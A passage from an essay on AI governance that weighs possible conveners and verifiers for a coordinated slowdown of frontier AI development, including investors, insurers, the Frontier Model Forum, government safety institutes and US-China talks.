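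One of Friedman's precedents supports combining moral authority with money. In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister, wrote principles for American companies in South Africa under apartheid, and large investors used them to influence how the companies treated workers. Ten years later Sullivan renounced the principles and called for a total boycott. Investors could similarly adopt an academy's standard for AI, but the academy would have to be willing to say publicly if the standard was not working.

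Insurers could charge more to cover a developer that did not follow the standard. This would work best for ordinary accidents, since no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has the technical knowledge that a church lacks, so it would be a sensible place to draft an incident-reporting form. But it would have the weakest claim to neutrality as the convener of a slowdown, because its members would be judging their own conduct and paying the staff who helped them do it.

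Government AI safety institutes would make better verifiers than conveners. The IDAIS proposal from Venice, which would tie market access to international standards, would give the institutes influence over companies. But each institute answers to its own government, so a Chinese or American developer would have little reason to open its records to the other country's institute.

Governments can bind every company in their territory, and they have made faster progress with each other than any outside convener has. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, recommended that Washington and Beijing set up an "AI red phone" and define the threats that would justify slowing down. It also proposed a working group that included scientists, companies and safety organisations. The incident channel the two governments agreed on later that month resembles the red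 phone. In November Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

They have shown much less interest in slowing down. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises the two governments to limit their dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices, without arms-control bargaining. If officials follow that advice, somebody else will have to explore how a shared delay might work.

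An outside convener could also help the American and Chinese governments prepare for talks. At their first AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A convener who had asked both governments for their agendas might have noticed the mismatch beforehand.

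The Center for American Progress recommends that, if the two governments will not engage seriously, other countries, companies and civil society continue the discussion until they do. American and Soviet scientists did this with missile defence. Their first papers on the subject came eight years before the 1972 treaty, and AI developers are unlikely to have that long.
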